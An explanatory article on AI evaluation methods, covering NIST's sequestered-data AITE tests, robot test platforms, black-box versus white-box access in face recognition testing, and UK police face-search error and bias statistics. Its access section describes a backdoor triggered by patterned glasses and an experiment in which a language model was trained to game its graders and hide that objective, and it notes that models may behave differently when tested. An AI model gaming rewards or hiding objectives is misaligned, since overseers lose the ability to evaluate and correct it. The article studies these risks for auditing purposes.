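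On 27 July, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests AI models on sequestered data. NIST acts as a neutral third party between two groups of volunteers. Data providers submit an original data set that others can't access, along with a meaningful task, and NIST tests leading models on it for them. Model providers submit a model and learn how it performs on a growing number of tasks and how it compares with others on the same data. Anyone who accepts the rules can take part. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the agency will protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.

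This arrangement keeps the data secret from everyone except the organisation that supplied them. If one company provided both a data set and a model, it would have an advantage over its competitors, so NIST has to watch for such cases.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests so far. In each, a model receives images and a written prompt and answers in text. In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* page had scores for one model, listed as "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better. The last column, calculated from NIST's formulas, shows what a program could score without using the images.

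| Test | Trials | Metric | Example Model 1 (95% interval) | Score without looking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum dot control | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or lower |
| Human genome variant curation | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) | 0.5 |
| Public safety visual event recognition | 3,000 | Detection cost function | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) | 1 |

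Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons, and physicists have to tune them by adjusting voltages. The model receives part of a diagram of a device's electrical response and has to give the probabilities that it shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. The NIST (2026) specification calculates the error by squaring the difference between each probability and its reference value, then averaging the squares over the three states and over all the images. If the correct answer is definitely a single dot, a model that always gives each state a probability of one third gets an error of (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) / 3 = 0.22. Example Model 1 did worse, probably because it was overconfident. A model that always puts 100% on one state gets an error of 0.67 whenever it is wrong, so it would score 0.27 if it were wrong on about 40% of the images.

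In the genome test, the model is given an image of sequencing data and a list of supposed variants, which are places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. It has to decide whether the whole list is correct. NIST (2026) averages the rate at which the model accepts faulty lists and the rate at which it rejects correct ones, so a program that accepts every list scores 0.5. Example Model 1 again did slightly worse than that, and with 10,000 trials the interval is narrow enough to rule out chance as the explanation. Most regions of the genome contain no variants, so NIST deliberately chose difficult ones. The score therefore can't predict how often the model would err across a whole genome.

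In the public safety test, the model receives three frames from a video and classifies whether they show an event that emergency services should know about. The videos show actors following scripts, filmed mostly from a distance. When there is an event, the frames come from its start, middle and end. The test therefore leaves out finding the event in the video, which is a large part of what a real monitoring system would have to do.

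NIST (2026) scores this test by adding the share of events missed to the share of false alarms, with a heavy weight on the false alarms:

score = miss rate + β × false alarm rate, where β = (20 / 1) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 1,980

The first fraction means that a false alarm counts 20 times as much as a miss, and the second that real events make up 1% of cases. With this weight, one false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score, so Example Model 1 must have raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events. This would be an impressive result, but the weighting is odd, because missing a fire seems much worse than making a dispatcher look at three pictures. If NIST swapped the values for a miss and a false alarm in the specification, β would be about 5, and the model could have had a false alarm rate of up to 1.4% with the same score.

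The three specifications also differ in how carefully NIST checked the reference answers. For the quantum dots, an algorithm produced the labels and four experts independently inspected all of them. This is thorough, although people are more likely to accept a label they are shown than to choose the same one themselves. For the genome test, an expert spot-checked the data, which came from several sequencing technologies. For the public safety test, human annotators labelled the videos, but the specification describes no check of their work. None of the three specifications gives a measure of agreement such as kappa, and outsiders can't calculate one because the data are secret.

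Example Model 1 is an open-source model released in autumn 2025, and NIST dates all three data sets to April 2026. The test images therefore can't have been in its training data, unless older source material such as the videos was already public. For newer models, this protection will depend on NIST keeping the data secret. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a leaderboard that identifies models by name, but there is no sign of a named model yet, so buyers can't yet use AITE to compare products.

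NIST also warns that results on AITE's tasks should not be expected to resemble results on new data and tasks. Some generalisation might become possible with many more tasks, and NIST eventually wants hundreds. In the early phases, it will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to integrate, so the first tests won't be representative of the jobs people give to AI. The first results support the warning, because the public safety score gave no indication that the same model would do worse than chance on the genome test.

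### Simulated situations and real robots

An evaluator who can't collect enough real data can generate synthetic data, which Adel and colleagues recommend for creating particular test scenarios. But a system may do well on synthetic data by learning regularities of the simulator that don't exist in the real world. *QDA2* (2023) describes a public collection of quantum dot data with about 300,000 noisy simulated measurements and only 12 real ones, far too few to show whether a method that works on the simulated measurements also works on real devices. AITE's 641 images come from experiments, but each shows only a small region of a diagram, so several may come from the same device.

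LNE faces the same choice with robots, and its LEIA laboratory has three platforms for them. On LEIA Simulation, which opened in 2023 according to DirectIndustry's *Evaluating AI*, the robot exists only as a program in a virtual environment. LNE can run it through several million variations of the environment and repeat any of them exactly. But simulating the robot's movements tests only the algorithm, without the control loop or the robot's processing time. For example, a robot that moves at one metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds to process an image travels 30 centimetres before it reacts. A simulation without this delay might show the robot stopping safely in front of a person it would hit in reality.

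LEIA Immersion, which opened in May 2024, puts a real robot in front of a 300-degree screen showing a simulated scene, such as a hospital or a vineyard. Cameras track the robot, and its digital twin copies its movements in the simulation, so the scene changes as the robot moves. The robot uses its own computer and battery, so the test again includes processing delays, and LNE can still change the scene as often as it likes. Jourdain put the cost of the platform at about 1.5 million, presumably euros, which is similar to the cost of equipment for conventional vibration tests.

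A projected scene still leaves out much of the physical world. When a robot arm reaches for a projected cup, LNE can measure whether it moves to the right place at the right speed, but not whether it would drop or break a real cup. A laser sensor pointed at the screen would measure the distance to the screen rather than to the objects shown on it, unless the simulator supplied it with artificial readings.

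LEIA Action uses physical test courses that include rough terrain, labyrinths, and handles and valves for the robot to turn. A climatic chamber varies the temperature, and cameras measure the robot's movements. A wheel can physically get stuck on these courses, but LNE has to build every situation, so it can test far fewer of them. A course also never exactly matches the place where the robot will work. Jourdain gave the example of a nursing home, where even different stairs may affect the result.

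The platforms are most useful together. LNE could simulate a million situations, then rebuild a few of those in which the robot failed on a physical course. If the real robot fails there too, the simulated failures become more credible. LNE would also need to rebuild some situations in which the simulated robot succeeded, because the simulator may leave out hazards, such as wet floors, that make the real robot fail.

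## Why the system is tested as a black box, and what more access would show

Once the test data are ready, the laboratory can run the system on them without looking inside it. Jourdain told DirectIndustry that LNE doesn't see a company's code, and that an independent evaluation can work "entirely as a black box". Critics think an evaluator misses too much this way. NIST's face recognition evaluations are a good case for judging that criticism, because NIST publishes the rules, the programming interface and the results.

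### How NIST runs a face recognition test

The simplest of these evaluations covers one-to-one verification, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. A border gate does this when it compares a traveller's face with a passport photo. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) sets out the interface, meaning the commands that NIST's program sends to every developer's software and the form in which the software must answer.

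NIST's program has the software load its settings, turn each photograph into a template (a block of data that represents the face), and compare two templates to produce a similarity score. The developer decides what goes into the template. If the software can't find a face, it still has to return a template that the comparison step can handle, so that one bad photograph doesn't halt the run. The software may take up to 1.5 seconds to make a template from a 640 × 480 pixel photograph, and up to a tenth of a millisecond to compare two templates. Both limits apply to the median time, because NIST can't control the slowest case.

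The developer then freezes a version by compiling the software, including the trained model, into a library, a file that a computer can run but people can't easily read. The file name contains the company's name and a three-digit number that goes up by one with each submission. NIST publishes results under that name and number, so every score can be traced to one version.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) also forbids the software to learn from the test images, since buyers nearly always use such software as shipped. The software may not contact a server either, because the company could then collect the secret photographs or work out the answers elsewhere. If NIST catches software trying to connect, it stops all the company's tests and deletes the company's reports. A developer may submit only one version every four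 months, partly to limit how far it can tune its software to the test data.

Before submitting, the developer runs the library on a set of validation images. This step checks that the software gives the same output on NIST's computers as on the developer's, as NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) explains for a related test on video. If the outputs differ, the developer can send a corrected version or ask NIST to go ahead anyway. NIST then times the software and runs the full test only if the software is fast enough.

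In the full test, NIST's program feeds in photographs from its sequestered collections and records a similarity score for each pair. Some pairs show the same person and others show two different people. Whoever uses the software will have to choose a threshold, and will treat any pair that scores at or above it as the same person. This can go wrong in two ways:

false non-match rate = same-person pairs scoring below the threshold / all same-person pairs

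false match rate = different-person pairs scoring at or above the threshold / all different-person pairs

Suppose NIST compares 10,000 same-person pairs and 10 million different-person pairs. If 10 of the different-person pairs score at or above a given threshold, the false match rate is one in a million. If 200 of the same-person pairs score below it, the false non-match rate is 2%. A higher threshold would accept fewer impostors but reject more genuine travellers, so NIST reports a curve showing both rates across many thresholds.

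The similarity scores mean little without these rates. In the June presentation *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) gives several algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave 6,803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because with either algorithm fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent Thales gave 2,521, but nearly half of all different-person pairs would reach that score, so it had failed to recognise Lennon. To compare products fairly, NIST therefore has to set a separate threshold for each, so that all have the same false match rate.

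NIST has since split the programme, formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test, into one part for recognising people and another for analysing images, for example to estimate a person's age. The procedures for taking part have not changed, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page last updated in April 2025.

### Reasons for testing from the outside

Jourdain's main reason for black-box testing was that LNE evaluates the results and performance of a product. This suits most clients. An airport choosing between two face recognition products needs to know how many travellers each will wrongly turn away, and it can't learn that from a description of the neural network. The argument is weaker if the airport plans to replace its cameras next year. The error rate then applies to conditions that will soon be gone, and someone who knew what the software relies on might be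 able to predict whether the new cameras will make it less accurate.

A black-box test also works for competing designs, including those invented after the test began. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, exactly repeated a 2013 test in which software searched for police photographs in a collection covering 1.6 million people. The best algorithm failed to put the right person at the top of its list in 4.1% of searches in 2013 and 0.23% in 2018, an eighteenfold improvement. Between the two tests, developers had largely replaced their old methods with deep neural networks. If NIST had based its test on the internal steps of the old algorithms, it would have had to start again and could not have measured the improvement so directly.

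Black-box testing also lets NIST rank a newcomer's software against that of established suppliers without knowing how it works. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) describes how TrueSight Laboratories, a "mystery American developer", rose rapidly up the leaderboard in September 2026.

But developers have to adapt their software to the common interface, and the version they send may not be for sale. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) requires a stable program but not a commercially available one. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier whether the product on sale is the numbered version that NIST tested.

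Black-box testing also protects developers' trade secrets. Under the agreement, NIST treats submissions as confidential business information and doesn't share them without permission. This confidentiality probably helps explain why so many companies take part. The 2018 report by Grother and colleagues covered 127 algorithms and, by their account, a substantial majority of the face recognition industry. If NIST had demanded source code, it might have learned more about each algorithm but tested far fewer.

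Secrecy mainly serves the developers, however, and does not make findings more accurate. Companies also have an interest in understating how much access an evaluator needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites Google's 2021 lobbying on the EU's AI Act. Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. The paper calls this claim unsubstantiated.

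NIST also has to protect its test images. They include photographs of child abuse, which developers in most countries can't legally possess, so developers have to send their software to NIST to have it tested on them. This is a reason to run the test at NIST, but it doesn't explain why the software is tested as a black box, because the images would have to stay at NIST even if it could read the code.

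Evaluators also want to stay out of the design. Jourdain linked black-box testing to LNE's duty of impartiality and added that it is not LNE's job to suggest how developers should proceed. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, give a technical reason to keep testing separate from development. If a developer's data contains no photographs taken at night, the test set split off from it won't either, and the final check will not reveal that the system fails in the dark. A tester who works from the conditions of use, without the developer's data, is more likely to notice the gap.

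This is a convincing reason to write the test independently, but a less convincing one for not looking at the system at all, since a financial auditor reads a company's books without running the company. An evaluator who has studied a design may still come to see the task as the developer does, and test only what the design was meant to handle. The laboratory can avoid this by fixing the test plan and running the black-box test before it looks at anything else.

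Avrin gave ActuIA a more philosophical reason. Evaluators test the whole system, Avrin said, and one can even argue that intelligence belongs to the black box as a whole, so it makes no sense to divide it among the components. This argument has some merit, because an excellent face matcher is of little use if the camera takes only blurred pictures, and testing the matcher alone would not reveal the problem.

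But LNE itself divides systems into parts, as it did in the ROSE and METRICS robot competitions. NIST does too. It describes its fingerprint test as covering the algorithms at the core of an identification system, "not the system itself", and its 2018 face recognition report did not cover automated border gates as complete systems.

If intelligence belongs to the whole system, as Avrin argues, evaluators should test the whole system, but they may still learn something by looking inside it. Choosing what to test is separate from choosing whether to look inside. An evaluator can run a black-box test on a single component, as NIST does, or study the weights of a complete system.

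### Not looking and not understanding

Avrin also used "black box" for systems that no human can understand. NIST's evaluation shows how much this differs from a decision not to look inside a system. The library that a developer submits includes the trained model, so NIST already has the weights, though in compiled form. NIST has agreed to use the software only for the test and to rerun earlier tests if someone finds errors. That agreement is the main reason NIST does not examine the model's internals. Even if it did, reading the weights would not explain why the software mistook two brothers for the same man.

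The weights can help an evaluator who doesn't understand what any of them mean. For example, an evaluator may want to know how each pixel in a photograph affects the similarity score. Without the weights, the evaluator could change one pixel at a time and run the software again. A black-and-white photograph of 640 × 480 pixels has 307,200 pixels, so at 1.5 seconds a run this would take more than five days on one processor core. With the weights in a usable form, a computer can calculate the effect of all the pixels together, called the gradient, in about the time of a few ordinary runs. The evaluator can then use the gradient to find a tiny change to the photograph that makes the software confuse two people.

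More efficient black-box attacks need far fewer runs than this pixel-by-pixel method, but an evaluator with the gradient can try many more attacks in the same time. This matters more when people are likely to try to fool the system, as at a passport gate. The gradient adds little to the evaluation of a weeding robot, which few people would want to fool. Avrin told ActuIA that LNE had seen no real improvement in resistance to such attacks, but distinguished them from rare situations that could arise in normal use. Avrin considers protection against deliberate attacks mostly a matter for cybersecurity.

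Avrin also found it reassuring that humans are often black boxes, since we recognise a familiar face at once without listing its features. The comparison is less reassuring when the software fails in ways that people don't. Grother's presentation includes photographs shrunk to 32 × 24 pixels, too small to show much of a face. A person shown two of these would probably say they couldn't tell whether it was the same man, while face recognition software can give two different people a high similarity score. NIST found this with a black-box test, but only because someone thought to try such small pictures.

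### The case for more access

Casper and colleagues think that auditors of AI systems generally need access to more than inputs and outputs. They include fine-tuning, or training the model further, in white-box access. They treat access to code, training data and the developer's own test results separately and call it "outside-the-box" access. The distinction is useful because a company can let an auditor read its training records without handing over the model, or the reverse. Several of them work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access, but their arguments can be judged on their merits.

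Nobody can test every possible input, so the evaluator has to guess which ones matter. Testers usually assume that similar cases give similar results, which Wiesbrock and Großmann call the uniformity hypothesis. In their example, a tester of car brakes divides speeds into ranges and assumes that a test at 3.1 kilometres an hour will turn out like one at 4.9. The assumption is reasonable for brakes, whose behaviour follows from known rules, but riskier for a neural network.

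The assumption doesn't help if someone has hidden a fault on purpose. Suppose a programmer has trained a face recognition model so that anyone wearing glasses with a certain pattern matches a particular passport. If one photograph in a million shows that pattern, a test with 10,000 photographs has only a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the result would look like an ordinary mistake. Casper and colleagues are right that black-box tests are unreliable for finding such backdoors. An evaluator with the weights and the training data has more ways to search, but failing to find a backdoor still wouldn't prove there is none.

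They also object that an evaluator with only black-box access can't study the components separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, the evaluator can't tell whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. This matters to anyone who plans to use the model without the filter.

Evaluators can reduce this problem without opening the system, as NIST does through its interface. The software makes templates and compares them in separate steps, so NIST can report how often it fails to make a template. The software also has to return its estimate of each eye's position. If it places an eye on a shirt button, it probably failed to find the face. If it places both eyes correctly, the fault is more likely to lie in a later step. The eye positions are an intermediate result, so this is not strictly a black-box test, although NIST calls it one. Developers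 reveal very little by supplying them.

A black-box test can also give a misleading answer. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still be biased in how it reaches decisions. For example, software might screen 100 job applicants from each of two towns. In the first town, 30 applicants are well qualified, and the software recommends all 30. In the second, 60 are well qualified, and it recommends 30 of them. Both towns have a success rate of 30%, but a well-qualified applicant from the second town is half as likely to be recommended as one from the first.

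The evaluator could also expose the bias without more access, either by comparing only the qualified applicants or by submitting the same application twice with a different town each time. But the evaluator would first have to suspect that the town mattered. Someone who could examine the model or its training data might find the bias without already suspecting it.

Developers who know the test can also make the problem worse by correcting the system's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. Sequestered data make this much harder, but they protect less against a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

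Explanations of a system's decisions are the hardest thing to get without access to its internals. Casper and colleagues note that people harmed by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation in the European Union, but they consider black-box methods of producing one often unreliable. A black-box test can still explain some failures in terms of the inputs. In their 2018 report, Grother and colleagues attributed most of the best algorithms' remaining errors to long-term ageing and injury, but their test could not show what inside the software made those faces difficult.

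Grother's 2026 presentation has a more troubling example. NIST compared photographs of different men aged 20 to 35 using one algorithm from the company Innovatrics, with the same threshold for everyone. Pairs of men born in Poland produced a false match about once in 24,000 comparisons, while pairs born in Ghana did so about once in 1,550, or fifteen times as often. NIST needed only inputs, outputs and the men's countries of birth to find this difference, but the figures don't show its cause. The developer may have had too few West African faces in its training data, trained the model badly on the faces it had, or made some other mistake. Training records might settle the first question.

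The last objection is that black-box results offer little help with repair. According to Casper and colleagues, white-box attacks find stronger examples of failure, which developers can add to the training data, and interpretability tools allow more precise debugging. This is true, but access to a system's internals helps less with repairing a neural network than with repairing ordinary software. Wiesbrock and Großmann explain that a trained network has no explicit rule for a programmer to correct, as a conventional program does, so it usually needs more training.

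The developer already has full access to its own model, but it often lacks an independent measurement of where the model fails, which a black-box test provides. Grother told AFCEA, a US association for military communications, that a developer who sees a rival do much better also learns that better performance is possible and may rework its own system. If a developer wants the laboratory to help find the faulty step, it can disclose some of its processing, as Jourdain suggested.

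### An experiment with different levels of access

The dispute would be easier to settle if more experiments had compared evaluators with different levels of access to the same model. Anthropic ran one in 2025, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score well with the programs that grade answers during training, even when this made its answers worse. For instance, it had learned that these programs gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

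Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all of them discovered the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

This result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from only four teams. If exactly one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The teams may also have differed in skill. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from their success which mattered more. Searching the training data was one of the methods that worked, so a laboratory might get much of the benefit from the data alone.

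The teams' task was also very different from NIST's. They had to find out what, if anything, was wrong with a model without knowing what to look for, whereas NIST measures how often a program makes two predefined kinds of error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that black-box access is a handicap in an open-ended investigation, but it gives no reason to doubt NIST's error rates.

### What more access costs

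An evaluator who wants to inspect a model's internals needs the developer's consent or a law that requires access, and must keep what it sees secret. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk of leaks. One is "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis on the model through an interface that stops them from copying the weights. Others are secure rooms and legal agreements like those auditors already use in other industries. These measures would address much of the concern about leaks, though somebody would have to build and pay for them.

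Products are harder to compare when evaluators examine their internals. If an evaluator finds that one group of neurons in a product responds to spectacles, a rival product may have no equivalent group, and a different kind of model may have no neurons at all. The result would be a separate study of each product, which could be very informative but would not help a buyer choose between them. White-box work also takes specialists' time for every system, while NIST can run the same program on every library it receives.

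More access also makes evaluators somewhat less independent. Those who study a system's internals will often need the developer to explain the code, supply the records and provide tools, so they rely on the developer to be honest and leave nothing out. A black-box evaluator needs little more from the developer than the system itself.

It therefore makes sense for a laboratory to start with the same black-box test for everyone and ask for more access only if the results are puzzling or the possible harm is serious. Casper and colleagues would probably want more access from the start for the most powerful models. But they also recommend, more modestly, that auditors state how much access they had and which methods they used, which a laboratory could do at no cost. A reader who knows that the evaluator saw only outputs will not mistake a low error rate for evidence that the model has no backdoor.

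The table gives the least access that can answer some typical questions about a face recognition system.

| Question | Least access needed |
| --- | --- |
| How often does it confuse two people in photographs like those in the test? | Black box |
| Is it more accurate than a rival product? | Black box, with the same test for both |
| Does it make more errors for some groups of people? | Black box, with test photographs labelled by group |
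| Did it miss a match because it failed to find the face? | Grey box, for example the estimated eye positions |
| Were the test photographs in its training data? | Training data |
| Does it make more errors for one group because that group was rare in training? | Training data, and possibly the chance to retrain the model |
| Can an attacker fool it? | Black box to show that a particular attack works, weights to search thoroughly for others |
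| Does it contain a backdoor? | Weights and training data for a serious search, though no level of access can guarantee an answer |
| Is the product on sale the version the laboratory tested? | The supplier's release records, or a copy of the product to compare with the tested version |

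## From scores to findings: uncertainty and a police face-search test

A black-box test gives the laboratory thousands of scores. To turn them into findings, the laboratory has to estimate how far off its error rates could be. If someone wants a pass or fail result, it also needs a rule for how to account for that uncertainty. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) is a good example because it reports error rates with their uncertainties, and the police then had to decide what to do about them.

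The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the test of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, which police forces used to search the Police National Database for unknown suspects. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results, officers can search about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain, and make around 25,000 searches a month. An officer submits a picture, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and the software lists the people in the database who look most like the person pictured. A trained operator and then an investigating officer are supposed to check these candidates before anyone acts on them.

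### How NPL set up the test

The test photographs date from 2022, when the Metropolitan Police needed them for an evaluation of software from another company, NEC. They show 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, some from agencies for actors and extras and some from the police cadets. Each volunteer posed for custody-style photographs against a plain background. Photographers also took pictures of the volunteers with a smartphone and a digital camera, indoors and outdoors, and all but one volunteer took selfies. This gave 3,914 photographs, nearly ten per person.

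NPL mixed the volunteers' photographs with about 180,000 filler images, which were real custody photographs of about 116,000 other people. The filler set had about 30,000 images from each of six groups: Asian, Black and White women, and Asian, Black and White men. Every volunteer from these groups therefore had roughly the same number of possible lookalikes in the database, which makes comparisons between the groups fairer.

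NPL then ran two kinds of search. In the first, it put one custody-style photograph of each volunteer into the database and searched with their remaining 3,513 photographs, so there was always a true match. In the second, it removed the volunteer's own photograph from the database and searched with all 3,914, so any match was a mistake.

### Two error measures and a threshold

NPL calculated one rate for each kind of search:

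true positive identification rate = searches that return the true match / searches with a true match in the database

false positive identification rate = searches that return anyone above the threshold / searches with no true match in the database

The threshold is again the similarity score that counts as a match. NIST calculates its false match rate per pair of photographs, but NPL calculates its false positive rate per search, and each search gives the software about 180,000 chances to make a mistake. The two rates therefore can't be compared directly.

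With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It put the right person second in two others and couldn't process the last photograph. This is nearly perfect, but software with no threshold always returns somebody, even when the person isn't in the database. Raising the threshold removes false candidates at the cost of some true ones:

| Threshold | True matches found | Searches with a false positive |
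| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The best threshold depends partly on how often the person being searched for is in the database. Suppose the police make 1,000 searches and only 100 are for people in the database. At 0.9, the software finds 92 of them and returns no false candidates. At 0.8, it finds 99, but 24 of the other 900 searches return a candidate. At 0.7, it finds all 100 or nearly all, but 293 of the other searches return a candidate. About three quarters of the searches that produce a candidate are then for people who aren't in the database.

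### Differences between groups

The overall rates average over large differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The table gives NPL's standard errors in brackets.

| Group | Volunteers | False positives at 0.8 | True matches found at 0.9 |
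| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% (0.9) | 96.9% (1.0) |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% (2.2) | 99.0% (0.5) |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% (2.6) | 90.1% (2.1) |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% (0.3) | 83.0% (2.9) |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% (0.1) | 92.1% (1.3) |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% (0.0) | 90.5% (1.5) |

Age mattered as well. The false positive rate was 5.2% for volunteers in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

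A false positive harms the person the software wrongly returns from the database, who may become a suspect, but it doesn't directly harm the person in the submitted picture. NPL found that most of the people returned belonged to the same group as the person in the picture, so the high false positive rate for Black women mainly exposes other Black women to suspicion.

NPL also calculated what would happen if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the top false candidates and White men 29%. With equal numbers of searches for each group, the shares would be 37% and 4%. NPL concluded correctly that the choice of people to search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does, but the bias is still not small. In the arrest figures NPL used, only 1% of those arrested were Black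 women and 69% were White men. Black women's share of the false candidates would therefore be about nine times their share of arrests, and White men's would be less than half of theirs.

### Why ten photographs of one person are not ten people

A standard error estimates how much a rate would typically vary if the laboratory repeated the test with other volunteers. The true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one. If every search were independent of the others, the textbook formula for the overall false positive rate at 0.8 would give

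standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.027 × 0.973 / 3,914) = 0.0026

or 0.26 percentage points. NPL doesn't report this figure. Its own standard error is 0.5 points, about twice as large.

The searches aren't independent, because each volunteer supplied several photographs. Statisticians call this clustering. If the database contains someone who looks very like a volunteer, the software may confuse the two in photograph after photograph. In the extreme case, all ten photographs of each volunteer would give the same result, and the 3,914 searches would contain only as much information as 401 independent ones.

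NPL spelled out how it deals with clustering in a later test of software that watches live video, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It calculates a separate error rate for each volunteer, then takes the average and the spread of these personal rates:

standard error = s / √(number of people)

where s is the standard deviation of the personal rates.

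The Corsight results show how much difference this can make. The same volunteers had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the system gave seven false alerts in 3,988 walks, all for three people. NPL's rates for each group imply that five of the alerts were for one Black woman, one was for a Black man and one was for an Asian man. Their personal rates were therefore 50%, 10% and 10%, and the rate for each of the other 398 volunteers was zero. The average across all the volunteers is 0.17%, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.13 points, which matches NPL's figure. Treating all the walks as independent would have given 0.07 points. Without the woman who triggered five alerts, the measured rate would have been 0.05%.

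For Cognitec, the ratio of the two standard errors is 0.5 / 0.26 = 1.9, and its square is 3.7. The 3,914 searches therefore gave roughly as much information as 3,914 / 3.7, or about 1,050, searches for different people. The true rate probably lies between 1.7% and 3.7%, a range about twice as wide as the simple formula gives. Recruiting more volunteers would narrow the range much more than adding photographs of the same ones.

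The standard errors also show which differences between groups could be due to chance. NPL compared pairs of groups with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two rates by its own standard error. For Black women and Black men, this is

(9.9 − 0.4) / √(2.6² + 0.3²) = 3.6

If the software treated both groups alike, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand tests. The gap between all women and all men, 3.8% against 1.5%, gives only 2.2, or a chance of about one in forty. NPL counts anything below one in twenty as statistically significant, so both gaps qualify.

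But NPL's two main tables contain twelve such comparisons, counting each division by sex, ethnicity or age once. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A common correction divides the one-in-twenty limit by the number of comparisons, which here gives about one in 240. The gap between Black women and Black men and the differences between ethnic groups easily meet this stricter limit, but the gap between all women and all men does not. NPL said that such corrections "were not needed in this evaluation", which is fair for the main findings but less so for the overall gap between women and men.

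The size of some differences is much less certain than their existence. For White volunteers, the false positive rate and its standard error are both 0.04%. The two are equal when only one person has any false positives, and NPL's figures imply that this person was a White woman. Journalists later reported that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as White women. The software clearly did worse on Black women, but one more White woman with a lookalike in the database might have reduced the ratio to 50.

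### What no errors can show

At a threshold of 0.9, NPL saw no false positives. The formula for independent searches would give a standard error of zero, which can't be right, since nobody would conclude from one quiet afternoon that a burglar alarm never goes off by mistake. A better approach is to work out the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent searches is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives, to a close approximation,

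upper bound = 3 / n

NPL doesn't calculate this bound, but it is easy to work out from the number of searches. If all 3,914 searches were independent, the true rate could be as high as 3 / 3,914, or about 0.08%. If only the number of people counts, it could be as high as 3 / 401, or about 0.75%. In 25,000 searches for people who aren't in the database, these rates would produce about 20 and 190 false positives, respectively.

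The right answer lies between the two. If the photographs overlap in information as much as they did at 0.8, the bound is about 0.3%. Raising a threshold can only remove false positives, and the measured rate had already fallen from 2.7% at 0.8 to 0.2% at 0.85, so a rate of 0.75% at 0.9 is unlikely.

The bound is much looser for a single group. NPL reports a false positive rate of 0.0% at this threshold for all six groups of men and women, but this doesn't show that their true rates are equal. There were only 60 Black women, so if we count people rather than photographs, their true rate could be as high as 5%.

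### Statements of conformity and decision rules

When a laboratory issues a statement of conformity, it goes beyond reporting measurements and declares that a result meets, or fails to meet, a specified requirement. To do this, it needs a decision rule, fixed in advance, for how to account for measurement uncertainty.

The steel from the hardness test shows why. It measured 200 ± 6, and the customer needed at least 195. Under the simplest decision rule, the laboratory ignores the uncertainty and passes the steel because 200 is more than 195. A more cautious rule adds a guard band, a safety margin between the requirement and the result the laboratory will accept. With a guard band of 6, the steel would have to measure at least 201 to pass and less than 189 to clearly fail, so the laboratory can only report that the result is undecided.

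A decision rule also determines who bears the risk of a mistake. A guard band on passing protects the customer from soft steel, while one on failing protects the steelmaker from having good steel rejected. The parties should agree on the rule before the test, so that neither can argue for the rule that favors it once the result is known.

NPL used a pass mark for Corsight, unlike in the Cognitec test. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for officers, suggests that live face recognition should falsely match fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in most situations. NPL compared this 0.1% limit with the false positive rate for Black women, the group with the most false positives at the thresholds it examined. Because it had tested with a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, NPL divided the rates by 10 and by 100 to estimate them for the smaller watchlists that police might use.
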